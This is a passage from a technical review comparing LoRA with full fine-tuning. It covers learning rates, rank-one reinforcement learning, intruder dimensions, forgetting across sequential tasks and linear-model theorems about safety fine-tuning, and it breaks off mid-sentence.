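The researchers could explain why the best learning rate barely depends on the rank. BA is a sum of r rank-one pieces, and the 1/r in LoRA's formula turns the sum into an average, so the expected size of the first update is the same at any rank. The learning curves for different ranks were so close early in training that they worried a bug had made their program ignore the rank.

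A developer who switches to LoRA but keeps the old learning rate will probably conclude that LoRA learns badly. In the mathematics experiment by Lee and colleagues, with a batch size of 64, plain LoRA scored 9.1% at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 20.5% at about 6 × 10⁻⁴. Low rates can also make plain LoRA look worse than its variants. At the lowest rate He and colleagues tried, the variant LoRA-GA scored 64.1% on GSM8K, compared with 52.8% for plain LoRA.

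Lee and colleagues didn't test full fine-tuning, so their study can't settle whether LoRA learns less, but it shows how easily a comparison can go wrong. The higher learning rate that LoRA needs may also increase forgetting.

### Reinforcement learning at rank one

Thinking Machines got their most surprising result with reinforcement learning. They had Llama-3.1-8B write many answers to each problem in GSM8K or MATH, checked whether each final answer was right, and trained the model to make the better-scoring answers more likely. A rank-one adapter reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, as far as they could tell given the noise, and did so over a wider range of learning rates. They then trained Qwen3-8B on DeepMath, a larger and harder set of problems. With the best learning rate for each setting, progress was almost identical for every rank and for full fine-tuning, and both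 methods produced longer reasoning with backtracking and self-checks.

They had expected this because the reward contains so little information. In the MATH experiment, the model wrote 32 answers to each of about 10,000 problems. If checking each answer yields one bit, right or wrong, the whole run supplies at most about 320,000 bits. A rank-one adapter on Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters, nearly ten times that number. In supervised training, the model can learn from every token of a response, so a response of several thousand tokens may carry around a thousand times as much information as one of these checks.

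A more exact version of the argument goes as follows. Let R be the unknown rule that determines which answers earn a reward. The update after one answer is G = S × Adv. Here S is the direction in which the weights would have to move to make that answer more likely, and Adv, the advantage, says how much better the answer scored than the others. The model wrote the answer itself, so S depends only on the model and on chance, and whatever the update conveys about R has to come through Adv. This gives

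$$I(G; R \mid \text{history}) \le H(\mathrm{Adv}) \le \log_2 B$$

where I is the information that the update gives about R, H is the entropy of the advantage (its average information content) and B is the number of values it can take. Comparing an answer with the rest of its group allows more than two values, but 32 marks of right or wrong still contain no more than 32 bits. The true amount may be far lower. If the model never solves a problem, every answer gets the same score and the model learns nothing.

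This explains why a tiny adapter can store everything the rewards convey, but it doesn't guarantee that the adapter can produce the desired behaviour. One bit can specify whether a model should answer in French or German, but it doesn't determine how large a change to the weights either choice requires. Rank one probably suffices in mathematics because the original model already solves some of the problems and only has to do so more reliably.

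The evidence from other groups is mixed. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the experiments with the company's open software, compares rank-one LoRA with full fine-tuning on SmolLM3-3B. The two methods had matching average rewards during 500 steps of training on mathematics, with LoRA's learning rate set ten times higher. The guide gives no results for either model on new problems.

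Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, got a different result. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on about 17,400 mathematics problems and averaged its accuracy over six tests:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 40.5% |
| LoRA, r = 1 | 40.5% |
| LoRA, r = 8 | 42.3% |
| LoRA, r = 16 | 43.9% |
| LoRA, r = 32 | 42.5% |
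| Full fine-tuning | 44.9% |
| DoRA, r = 32 | 46.6% |

On these figures a rank-one adapter learned nothing measurable, and Yin and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning needs a minimum of trainable capacity. But every method in their main comparison used a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵, which can't have been best for both LoRA and full fine-tuning if LoRA's best rate is ten times higher. The other rates they planned to test with LoRA were all lower. The scores also look noisy, since r = 16 beat r = 32 by 1.4 points and the gap between r = 32 and full fine-tuning is only 2.4. I would put more weight on the experiments that tuned each method separately, but the failure at rank one is a good reason to choose a rank of 16 or 32, which uses only slightly more resources.

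Some researchers have trained fewer parameters than a rank-one adapter has. *TinyLoRA*, which *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses, builds its update from the frozen matrix's strongest singular directions and a set of fixed random matrices. It trains only the weights of that mixture, and there can be as few as one. The paper uses this method because a very small update makes it easier to prove how well a trained model will do on new problems. *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR* (2026) makes a more cautious claim about LoRA in general, which is that it matches full fine-tuning "in certain cases" but its behaviour is less well understood in reinforcement learning than in supervised training.

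### Graded rewards and preferences

These reinforcement-learning experiments all reward correct mathematics. In RLHF, the reward usually comes from a model that gives each answer a graded score, so an answer can provide more than one bit, but the limit rises slowly with the number of possible scores. A seven-point scale allows at most 2.8 bits per answer, and a score stored as a 16-bit number allows at most 16. At 16 bits each, 320,000 answers would provide 5.1 million bits. That is more than one bit per parameter in the rank-one adapter, but less than the 6 million bits the adapter could hold at two bits per parameter.

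Two other departures from the mathematics experiments matter more. One is a separate reward for each step or token, which could provide far more information about an answer than a single score at the end. The other is training on answers that the model didn't write. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method, learns from pairs of answers, one preferred to the other, without a separate reward model. The label on each pair provides only one bit of information. But if other models or people wrote the answers, the model can also learn good behaviour from the texts themselves, and the argument's assumption that S is independent of R fails. For such data it is safer to estimate the required capacity from the number of tokens, as in supervised training.

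Thinking Machines say that the figure of one bit per answer may apply only to policy-gradient methods, the kind they used. They didn't test preference training, so how much capacity it needs remains an open question.

### Six billion tokens of recent web pages

Larger datasets should be harder for LoRA, and Biderman and colleagues found a gap between LoRA and full finetuning in continued pretraining on up to 20 billion tokens. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, found almost none. They put adapters on the attention and feed-forward matrices of Gemma-3-1B and trained it on six billion tokens of educational web pages crawled after the model's knowledge cutoff. They then tested it with true-or-false and multiple-choice questions about news from before and after the cutoff.

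The next table gives the average score on the two question types and accuracy on a separate test of basic arithmetic. The score is macro-F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and counts each possible answer equally. Each row uses the learning rate with the best overall news score, which was 3 × 10⁻⁵ for full training and 3 × 10⁻⁴ for the adapters.

| Gemma-3-1B | News after cutoff | News before cutoff | Arithmetic |
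|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.46 | 0.455 | 55% |
| Full training | 0.52 | 0.50 | 53% |
| LoRA, r = 32 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 47% |
| LoRA, r = 128 | 0.545 | 0.49 | 51% |
| LoRA, r = 256 | 0.535 | 0.48 | 48% |

On recent news, LoRA at the higher ranks did slightly better than full training. That lead is hardly larger than the differences of up to 0.015 that Öncel and colleagues found between repeated runs on other models, so it is safer to call the methods equal. On Llama-3.2-3B, full training raised the score from 0.484 to 0.540, while LoRA reached 0.525 at r = 128 and 0.534 at r = 256.

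The smaller dataset doesn't explain why this result differs from Biderman and colleagues', because LoRA was already well behind after four billion tokens in their code experiment. Capacity, at least by the rule of thumb, doesn't explain it either, because Gemma-3-1B has only a billion weights and no adapter on it could have six billion parameters.

A better explanation is that the web pages contained little for the model to learn. Roughly 60 to 70 per cent of the addresses had appeared in earlier crawls, and training Gemma on nearly seven times as much lower-quality data gave the same overall score. Learning to write working programs from 20 billion tokens of code is a much larger change. The learning rate may matter too. Biderman and colleagues used the same rate for LoRA and full training on code, whereas Öncel and colleagues found that the best rate for LoRA was ten times higher. Part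 of the gap in the older study could therefore come from a rate that was too low for LoRA, although no one has repeated the 20-billion-token run at a higher one.

### Alignment data and the missing half of the comparison

Most alignment datasets are far smaller than either of these. Huang and colleagues used only 1,000 refusals in the experiment that halved a model's mathematics score. Even at 500 tokens each, they would total half a million tokens, well within the capacity of a rank-one adapter on a model with eight billion parameters. Larger chat collections need a higher rank. If the responses in Tülu-v2-mix's 326,000 samples averaged 300 tokens, they would contain about 98 million tokens, more than the 40 million parameters of an r = 16 adapter on Llama-2-7B but far fewer than the 640 million at r = 256. That fits with Biderman and colleagues' finding that r = 16 was enough for conversation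 but not for mathematics. So a developer can use LoRA without getting weaker alignment, provided that the rank, layers and learning rate are suitable.

But if LoRA learns as much as full fine-tuning, it may also forget as much. Thinking Machines measured loss and reward on the new task and did not test what happened to the model's other abilities. Lee and colleagues likewise compared scores on the new tasks, and mentioned forgetting as a separate reason to prefer one method over another.

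Öncel and colleagues measured both, and their results show no clear advantage for LoRA. In the table above, every adapter lost more arithmetic than full training did, including the r = 32 adapter, which had learned recent news as well as full training had. However, these are single runs, and the r = 128 and r = 256 adapters did slightly better than full training on the average of 13 general tests. The researchers also counted the questions each model newly got right and newly got wrong. Across 191 such comparisons, covering several models and learning rates and including the LoRA runs, each additional answer gained came with about 0.6 answers lost, and no run learned a lot while forgetting almost nothing. Some of this link must come from guessing, because a model that is unsure about a true-or-false question can switch its answer in either direction.

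## What the trained weights show about forgetting

Test scores show how much a model has forgotten, but not which changes inside the model are responsible. Several groups have therefore compared weight matrices before and after training. If they could identify the kind of change that causes forgetting, developers could choose training settings that avoid it.

### The rank of an unrestricted update

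LoRA's designers guessed that a new task needs only a low-rank change. Biderman and colleagues checked whether full fine-tuning, which can make any change, makes a low-rank one. They took the models they had trained on up to 20 billion tokens of code, subtracted the original weights, and computed the singular values of the difference, ΔW. Tiny random changes are enough to make every singular value of ΔW nonzero, so its exact rank says little. Instead they looked for the smallest number of directions, q, that accounts for 90% of the variance:

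$$\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_q^2}{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_n^2} \ge 0.9$$

After 250 million tokens, q was already 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter, and it grew with further training. It was higher in the feed-forward matrices than in the attention matrices, and higher in the middle layers than in the first and last.

This doesn't prove that learning to code needs a high rank. Biderman and colleagues point out that adding faint random noise to a weight matrix gives similar singular values. In a square matrix of pure noise, it takes about half the directions to reach 90% of the variance, so a large q could come from a few useful directions plus a lot of noise. There may also be low-rank solutions that full fine-tuning doesn't usually find. Thinking Machines' rank-one adapters matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning on mathematics, so such solutions exist for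 at least some tasks.

Biderman and colleagues analysed only continued pretraining, and warned that instruction fine-tuning might produce lower ranks. Two later studies suggest that full fine-tuning spreads its changes widely there too. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, trained RoBERTa-base, a small model for classifying text, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The update's effective rank, a measure of how evenly its strength is spread over directions, was more than 400 out of a possible 768. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, used a similar measure and found about 385 and 345 directions for two models with seven and eight billion weights.

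### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth and colleagues found that effective rank could not explain how LoRA and full fine-tuning differ in behaviour, so they looked at which singular vectors had changed. In a fully fine-tuned matrix, the ten strongest singular vectors matched those of the original matrix almost one to one, with similar singular values. In a LoRA matrix, some of the strongest vectors, which they called intruder dimensions, resembled none of the original ones.

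Resemblance here means cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. If the original matrix has singular vectors x₁, x₂ and so on, a singular vector y of the trained matrix is an intruder when

$$\max_i \left|\cos(y, x_i)\right| < \varepsilon$$

where ε is a threshold that the researcher sets, often 0.5. It may seem odd that a vector can be unlike every member of a complete set of perpendicular directions. In a plane it can't be, since every direction has a similarity of at least 0.71 to one of the two axes. But in n dimensions a vector can lie a little along each axis, and its greatest similarity can be as low as 1/√n, or about 0.016 when n is 4,096.

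The procedure for counting intruders needs only the two sets of weights:

1. Compute the singular value decomposition of a matrix before and after fine-tuning.
2. Take the k strongest singular vectors of the trained matrix. Shuttleworth and colleagues usually set k to 10.
3. Compare each of them with every singular vector of the original matrix, and keep the highest similarity.
4. Count the vector as an intruder if that similarity is below ε.
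5. Repeat for every matrix in the model and add up the counts.

Shuttleworth and colleagues applied this to RoBERTa-base models they had trained and to Llama-2-7B models that Biderman and colleagues had released. The Llama adapters had intruders at every usual rank, up to at least 256, while the fully fine-tuned models had almost none. An adapter with r = 2,048, trained on mathematics, had none and looked much like full fine-tuning. The random seed made little difference, and four LoRA variants also produced intruders.

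An intruder's singular value rises gradually during training as its direction shifts. LoRA's structure seems to promote this growth. Multiplying B by A exaggerates any unevenness in the two matrices, so the update tends to concentrate in a few strong directions. When Shuttleworth and colleagues gave A equal singular values, froze it and trained only B, the number of strong intruders dropped sharply.

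The contrast between the methods is weakest on code instructions, the dataset where LoRA had its largest advantage in forgetting. LoRA and full fine-tuning looked very similar on this dataset when the researchers counted intruder dimensions among all the singular vectors rather than just the strongest. They suggest that code is so different from ordinary language that both methods have to add new directions.

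### Forgetting at equal accuracy

Shuttleworth and colleagues used RoBERTa-base to test whether LoRA forgets less only because it learns less. They trained it separately on six classification tasks with full fine-tuning and with LoRA at ranks from 1 to 64. They measured forgetting by how well the model could still predict hidden words in a sample of its pretraining text. Full fine-tuning forgot more than LoRA on all six tasks, although accuracy on the new tasks was nearly equal. In judging whether one sentence follows from another, for instance, the fully fine-tuned model scored 87.5% and the LoRA models scored between 86.8% and 87.4%.

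That is good evidence against the simplest form of the objection, but it is not conclusive. Accuracy matches less closely on some tasks, such as WinoGrande, where full fine-tuning scored 65.8% and the r = 64 adapter scored 62.1%. More importantly, full fine-tuning used a single learning rate, 1 × 10⁻⁵, and lower rates reversed LoRA's advantage in experiments by Liu and colleagues.

Their results also show that LoRA's advantage depends on its settings. They trained an r = 8 adapter on the sentence task at several learning rates. Accuracy after five passes through the data was similar across these rates, but higher rates produced more intruder dimensions and more forgetting. At the highest rates, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning.

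The scaling factor α also affected forgetting. With α fixed at 8, as Hu and colleagues had set it for this model, the multiplier α/r shrinks as the rank rises, whereas α = 2r keeps it constant. Accuracy on the new tasks was about the same with α = 8, but every rank produced intruders and high-rank adapters forgot much more. These adapters also used less of their available rank. At r = 768, the effective rank was below 50, compared with more than 100 when α was 2r. So a developer who raises the rank without changing α may still get a concentrated update.

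The effect of rank itself is harder to determine from these experiments. Shuttleworth and colleagues kept α times the learning rate constant, so with α = 2r the r = 1 adapter trained at 64 times the learning rate of the r = 64 adapter. They found the most intruders at low ranks, but the higher learning rates could be responsible. When Xie and Alanwar varied the rank of adapters for Mistral-7B from 8 to 256 at one learning rate, the share of matrices with an intruder instead rose with rank, from 49% to 91%. A developer who wants to use rank to control forgetting therefore needs to know how the learning rate will change with it.

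### Whether intruders cause the forgetting

In the learning-rate experiment on RoBERTa-base, the number of intruders and the amount of forgetting had a rank correlation of 0.971, so ranking the models by either one gives almost the same order. For the Llama-2-7B models, the correlation was 0.59. The number of intruders had no statistically significant correlation with accuracy on the new task in either set of models. Longer training and higher learning rates increase both intruders and forgetting, so the two could rise together without one causing the other.

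Shuttleworth and colleagues therefore changed the intruders directly. In each trained matrix that had any, they took the strongest intruder, with singular value σ and singular vectors u and v, and rescaled it:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W_0 + \Delta W + (\lambda - 1)\,\sigma\,u v^{\top}$$

Setting λ to 1 leaves the model unchanged, and setting it to 0 removes the intruder. The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B as percentage changes from the unaltered fine-tuned model. Forgetting here means the rise in loss on text like the original training text.

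| Training data and rank | Accuracy, λ = 0.7 | Forgetting, λ = 0.7 | Accuracy, λ = 0.3 | Forgetting, λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, r = 16 | −2.7% | −28.2% | −15.0% | −46.5% |
| Mathematics, r = 64 | +0.3% | −14.2% | −5.8% | −29.1% |
| Mathematics, r = 256 | +0.5% | −15.5% | −0.1% | −33.3% |
| Code, r = 16 | −0.1% | −13.2% | −1.6% | −37.5% |
| Code, r = 64 | +0.3% | −4.3% | −5.0% | −12.7% |
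| Code, r = 256 | −0.9% | −7.0% | −4.3% | −12.8% |

In the best-known result, scaling the r = 256 mathematics adapter by λ = 0.3 reduced forgetting by a third and accuracy by only 0.1%. This is one of the most favourable cases; the same scaling reduced the r = 16 adapter's accuracy by 15%. Gentler scaling is more reliable, and at λ = 0.7 it reduced forgetting in every case and had little effect on accuracy in most.

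As a control on RoBERTa-base, the researchers weakened an original singular vector of similar strength next to the intruder, and forgetting increased. This shows that weakening any strong direction isn't enough to reduce forgetting. The control doesn't show whether intruders cause more forgetting than other parts of the update, because weakening an intruder also undoes some of the training.

Xie and Alanwar ran a test that comes closer to answering this. They first derived a threshold for each matrix, which they calculate from the singular values of the original weights. An intruder should appear when

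$$\frac{\alpha}{r}\,\sigma_1(BA) > \bar\theta$$

where σ₁(BA) is the largest singular value of the trained product and θ̄ is the threshold. Over 18 adapters, the predicted strength was within a factor of two of the measured one for 82% of matrices. That sounds better than it is, because the median measured strength for each adapter, used as a prediction for all its matrices, does about as well. The formula is more useful for telling matrices apart. Given one matrix with an intruder and one without, it ranks them correctly about 89% of the time.

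They then amplified the updates in only some of a model's matrices, either those above the threshold or those below it, adding the same total amount of change in each case. In Mistral-7B, amplifying the matrices above the threshold raised perplexity on encyclopedia text, a measure of how badly the model predicts each word, from 4.9 to 9,340. Amplifying those below it raised perplexity to only 39. Which matrices change therefore matters a great deal in that model, though both results describe a model pushed well past normal use. In Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, amplifying the matrices above the threshold did only about one and a half times as much damage as amplifying those below it.

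Xie and Alanwar also made artificial updates of equal size to see what produces an intruder. An update concentrated in one random direction produced intruders in every matrix they tried. When they aligned the update with the strongest original directions, it produced none, however strong they made it. When they spread it over 16 random directions, intruders appeared only once the update was about three times stronger. Full fine-tuning spreads its changes much more widely, so its strongest new direction was 100 to 200 times too weak to produce an intruder.

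Intruders help explain why some LoRA models forget more than others, but not why full fine-tuning usually forgets more than LoRA. Fully fine-tuned models have almost no intruders among their strongest directions, so their forgetting must come from something else, perhaps the combined effect of hundreds of small changes. Shuttleworth and colleagues suggest that when two models do equally well on the new task, developers should choose the one with fewer intruders. That is reasonable for comparing two adapters, but a developer who used it to choose between LoRA and full fine-tuning would almost always pick full fine-tuning, even on tasks where it forgot more.

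### Training on several tasks in turn

Developers often fine-tune a model several times, for example to follow instructions, then to refuse harmful requests, then to handle a particular subject. If each LoRA update adds intruders, they could accumulate. Shuttleworth and colleagues tested this by training RoBERTa-base on six tasks in sequence, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next. Performance on earlier tasks fell faster with LoRA than with full fine-tuning at every rank, and fastest at the lowest ranks. Each task trained with LoRA added its own intruders, whereas full fine-tuning preserved most of the model's original structure.

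*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* reports the reverse for BERT-base, a similar small model. After four tasks, with five random seeds for each method, average accuracy on the earlier tasks had fallen by 19.9 percentage points with full fine-tuning and by 0.6 with LoRA. A repeat on RoBERTa-base gave 24.2 and 1.7 points, so the choice of model doesn't explain the disagreement. The two protocols differ in several other ways:

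| | Shuttleworth and colleagues | BERT study |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the main sequence | Six | Four |
| Matrices with adapters | All linear layers except the embeddings | Two of the attention matrices in each layer |
| LoRA learning rate | From about 2 × 10⁻⁵ at r = 64 to 1.2 × 10⁻³ at r = 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ at r = 8 |
| Full fine-tuning learning rate | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Between tasks | Merge the adapter and start a new one | Not specified |
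| Test of an earlier task | Retrain the final classifier, then test | Test the current model |

The learning rate is probably the most important difference. The BERT study used the same rate for both methods, although LoRA usually needs one about ten times higher. Its LoRA adapters seem to have learned very little, so they had little to forget. Final accuracy was 64.5% for full fine-tuning and 59.5% for LoRA. Adding back what each method forgot gives the average accuracy just after training on each task, about 79% for full fine-tuning and 60% for LoRA. Always giving the more common answer would also score about 60% on the standard validation sets for these four tasks.

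The same study found a similar pattern in a longer sequence of six tasks. LoRA's average forgetting was still only 5.6 points, but accuracy on recognising paraphrases fell by about 36 points. Roughly 68% of the pairs in that validation set are paraphrases, so a model that switched from always answering yes to always answering no would also lose about 36 points.

Whether the final classifier is retrained probably matters as well. This classifier is the small layer that turns the model's internal representation of a text into an answer. Shuttleworth and colleagues retrained it before testing each old task, so they measured whether the information needed for the task was still in the model. Without retraining, a model can fail an old task simply because its classifier no longer fits the altered representation. Retraining the classifier might therefore recover some of the 19.9 points that full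 fine-tuning lost in the BERT study.

Merging would also explain part of the difference if the BERT study kept training a single adapter. A single adapter can't change a matrix by more than the adapter's rank, while six merged adapters can change it by up to six times that rank. Shuttleworth and colleagues take their result as a reason to keep a separate adapter for each task. That works when each request belongs to one task, but it's awkward for safety training, which has to apply to every request. No experiment here varies merging, learning rate and classifier separately, so the sequential results mainly show that LoRA doesn't generally protect against forgetting when a developer merges one adapter after another.

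### Which features each method uses

*On the Simplicity-Similarity Tradeoff of LoRA and Full Fine-Tuning*, presented at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, finds that the two methods also learn to rely on different features. Full fine-tuning favours simple features whatever the task ("simplicity bias"), while LoRA favours features that were already common in the original training data ("similarity bias").

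In refusal training, for example, a simple feature might be an alarming word, while an already common feature might be a broader notion of violence that the model learned from ordinary text. If LoRA builds on such existing notions, it may overwrite them less. This would also fit the suggestion that LoRA learns easily when training only brings out what a model can already do.

A bias towards familiar features is compatible with the finding that LoRA adds directions unlike any in the original weights, because a new direction in a weight matrix can combine features that the model already computes. Neither finding shows how much old ability survives, and the bias could be a drawback when the desired behaviour is really new.

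### A learning rate for both purposes

LoRA needs a high learning rate to learn as much as full fine-tuning, but high rates also produce intruder dimensions and forgetting. Biderman and colleagues advise LoRA users to try rates between 1 × 10⁻⁵ and 5 × 10⁻⁴ and pick the highest at which training stays stable. This makes sense for maximizing learning, but it may be poor advice for someone who wants the model to keep its old abilities.

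Xie and Alanwar measured both effects by training r = 256 adapters on mathematics at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, well inside the recommended range, and again at half that rate. They used GSM8K as the new task and measured forgetting by HellaSwag accuracy and the rise in perplexity on encyclopedia text.

| Model and learning rate | GSM8K | HellaSwag | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 64.6% | 53.4% | 4.71 |
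| Mistral-7B, 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 68.8% | 59.0% | 1.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 83.8% | 59.8% | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 83.0% | 59.6% | 0.14 |

For Mistral, halving the learning rate removed about three quarters of the rise in perplexity and more than half of the drop in HellaSwag accuracy from the original model's 62.6%, without lowering its GSM8K score. The share of matrices with intruder dimensions fell from 91% to 27%. Qwen had forgotten very little at the higher rate, so halving it made almost no difference. LoRA can therefore learn fully at a lower rate than the one at which forgetting becomes serious, but the gap between the two depends on the model.

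Lowering α had a similar effect. Xie and Alanwar used their thresholds to cap α in each layer of Mistral, which cut the rise in perplexity to 1.77, again with no loss on GSM8K. Setting one lower α for the whole model did about as well, and halving the learning rate did slightly better than either. But the thresholds also give an estimate of which models need gentler training. A developer can calculate them before training, but has to estimate the strength of the update from an earlier run, and Xie and Alanwar haven't tested whether an estimate from one model family works for another.

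The effect of learning rate on forgetting also varies by task. In *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning*, higher rates increased forgetting with both full fine-tuning and LoRA after training on satellite photographs, but only with full fine-tuning after training on pictures of pets.

Most of Xie and Alanwar's results come from single training runs, and they compare only the weights of LoRA and full fine-tuning. They show that a developer can make LoRA forget less without making it learn less, but they don't show that the result is better than a full fine-tuning run whose learning rate was chosen just as carefully.

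## Mathematical accounts of when a low rank protects old abilities

A mathematical account could, in principle, predict before training when a low rank will work. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) make the most explicit attempt in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*. They wanted to explain why LoRA had taught their reasoning models to refuse harmful requests with little loss of reasoning ability. They replaced the language model with linear regression, which is simple enough to solve exactly.

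### A base task and a new task

In this model, a task means turning an input x, a list of d numbers, into an output y, a list of k numbers. Only part of the input matters. Each task has a signal subspace, the set of directions that carry the information needed for the answer. Inputs vary along these directions with standard deviation s, and along all the others with a much smaller standard deviation σ, the noise. Multiplying the signal by a matrix Θ, the task's map, gives the right answer. The learner has one weight matrix W, and its average squared error is

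$$L(W) = s^2\,\lVert P(W-\Theta)\rVert_F^2 + \sigma^2\,\lVert (I-P)W\rVert_F^2$$

Here P keeps the part of a matrix that acts on the signal subspace, I − P keeps the rest, and the squared Frobenius norm ‖·‖²_F is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The first term is the error from having the wrong map. The second is the error from any weights that act on the noise and turn it into unwanted output.

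The base task stands for the ability that the developer wants to keep, and the new task for safety. Training starts from the base map, W = Θ_base, and then reduces the loss on the new task alone. Xue and Mirzasoleiman make three assumptions:

1. The signal subspaces of the two tasks are at right angles, so the tasks never need different answers from the same input direction.
2. Each task has some noise, but it is far weaker than the other task's signal. Inputs for the new task therefore vary slightly along the directions that the base task uses.
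3. The new task's ratio of signal to noise is greater than the ratio of the base map's largest singular value to the new map's smallest nonzero one. Learning any part of the new map then lowers the loss more than deleting any part of the old one. Only the third theorem needs this.

They also scale both tasks so that the correct output has the same average squared size, C. A model that always answered zero would have a loss of C, so a base loss of C means the old ability is gone.

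### The three theorems

The first theorem shows that full fine-tuning, run until the weights stop changing, reduces the loss on the new task to zero but leaves a loss of at least C on the base task. Noise in the new task's inputs causes this forgetting. The inputs vary slightly at random along the base task's directions, and the old weights turn this variation into errors. Full fine-tuning can eliminate the errors only by setting the old weights to zero, which it eventually does. Without the noise, gradient descent would leave the base map unchanged.

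The second theorem limits what LoRA can learn. It uses the intrinsic dimension of a matrix, which is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared largest singular value. If all the nonzero singular values are equal (a flat spectrum), the intrinsic dimension equals the rank. If one singular value dominates, it is close to 1. For an adapter of rank r,

$$L_{\text{new}} \ge C\left(1 - \frac{r}{\operatorname{intdim}(\Theta_{\text{new}})}\right)$$

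whenever the right-hand side is positive. With r = 16 and a new map of intrinsic dimension 64, for instance, at least 75% of C remains however long the training lasts.

The third theorem covers adapters with enough rank. If r is at least the rank of the new map, r_new, LoRA fits the new task almost perfectly, and

$$L_{\text{base}} \le C\,\frac{r - r_{\text{new}}}{\operatorname{intdim}(\Theta_{\text{base}})} + \text{a small term}$$

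Xue and Mirzasoleiman call the surplus r − r_new the overshoot. They prove that the best update of rank r uses r_new directions to learn the new map and each remaining direction to delete the strongest remaining part of the base map, since this removes the most noise. So the new task's loss pushes LoRA to erase the base task just as it pushes full fine-tuning, and a low rank protects the base task only by limiting how much the update can erase.

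### The cost of a rank that is too high

When the spectra are flat, the third bound is exact except for the small term. The table shows the base loss as a share of C when the new map has rank 1.

| Base map | r = 1 | r = 4 | r = 16 | r = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 100 | 0% | 3% | 15% | 63% |
| Rank 20 | 0% | 15% | 75% | 100% |

An adapter of exactly the right rank causes no loss of ability in either case. But if a developer picks r = 16 out of habit, the model loses 15% of the first ability and three quarters of the second.

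To be robust, the base map needs a high rank and a fairly even spread of strength across its directions. If a single direction accounts for half the squared norm of a map of rank 100, the intrinsic dimension is 2, and one surplus direction in the adapter erases half of C. In simulations, Xue and Mirzasoleiman used base maps whose singular values fall off gradually, with intrinsic dimensions of 1.2, 15.5 and 118.5. The strongest direction in these maps accounts for about 83%, 6.5% and 0.8% of the squared norm, respectively. No adapter rank kept both losses below 0.05 with the first map. Only a narrow range of ranks did so with the second, and a wide range did with the third.

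To apply this to language models, Xue and Mirzasoleiman argue that refusal has a low dimension and reasoning a high one. Some evidence supports the claim about refusal, since earlier work found that a single direction in a model's internal activity can control whether it refuses. The claim about reasoning rests on the intuition that reasoning is complex. No one has measured its intrinsic dimension, and a network with dozens of layers has no single map to measure. When LoRA failed to give a good trade-off on a small instruction-tuned model, they suggested that following instructions has a lower dimension than reasoning, also without measuring it. As long as researchers infer the dimension from LoRA's results, they can't use the theory to predict which abilities LoRA will preserve.

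They did measure the change that full fine-tuning made to a 14-billion-weight model trained on refusals. The change had an intrinsic dimension between about 40 and 100 in most layers. This fits their view that full fine-tuning makes many changes that refusal doesn't need, although some of the spread could be harmless noise, as with Biderman and colleagues' code models.

### Stopping early instead

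The first theorem describes full fine-tuning after unlimited training, and developers usually stop much sooner. Xue and Mirzasoleiman don't calculate how quickly the base task disappears, but their formula for gradient descent is enough to do so. Each step multiplies the remaining error along a direction by 1 − 2η times the variance of the inputs along that direction, where η is the step size. After t steps this gives

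$$\text{new map still unlearned} = (1-2\eta s^2)^t, \qquad \text{base map still intact} = (1-2\eta\sigma^2)^t$$

where s and σ are the new task's signal and noise. The model thus learns at a rate set by the signal squared and forgets at a rate set by the noise squared. With a signal of 1, noise of 0.1 and a step size of 0.25, the two factors are 0.5 and 0.995. The last column below leaves out the small contribution of the base task's own noise.

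| Steps of full fine-tuning | New map unlearned | Base map intact | Base loss, share of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 95% | 0.2% |
| 100 | about 0% | 61% | 16% |
| 600 | about 0% | 5% | 90% |

After ten steps, full fine-tuning has learned the new task and kept nearly all of the old one. It takes about a hundred steps to do as much damage as a fully trained adapter with r = 16 on the base map of rank 100. So early stopping also protects old abilities in this model, and the theorem doesn't show that a low rank is the only protection, or even the best. The developer has plenty of time to stop because forgetting is slower than learning by a factor of s²/σ², which is 100 here. The second assumption guarantees that this factor is large if the two tasks have signals of similar strength.

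Early stopping worked much less well in Biderman and colleagues' experiment on code instructions, where one epoch of full fine-tuning did more damage than four epochs of LoRA. The linear model must therefore leave out something that matters in practice. The tasks might share directions, but this would not explain LoRA's advantage if they require different outputs from a shared direction, because any method that learns the new task would then have to overwrite the old one there.

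Stronger noise is a better candidate. Suppose the new data vary a lot along the old directions, with σ = 0.7 in the example above. Ten steps of full fine-tuning then leave only 6% of the base map. A rank-one adapter could still keep all of it, but if the base task's signal is also 1, the adapter's loss on the new task would stay at 49% of C, because the old weights still turn noise into errors. LoRA would then learn less and forget less than full fine-tuning, which matches the title of Biderman and colleagues' paper but not their code-instruction result, where LoRA learned just as much.

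### Updates at right angles to the old weights

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, explain LoRA's success in safety training by the direction of the update. They start from the singular vectors on the input side of a matrix, which are the input directions it responds to. Let V₀ contain these vectors for the original weights W₀, and V_Δ those for the update ΔW. If the two sets are nearly at right angles, so that

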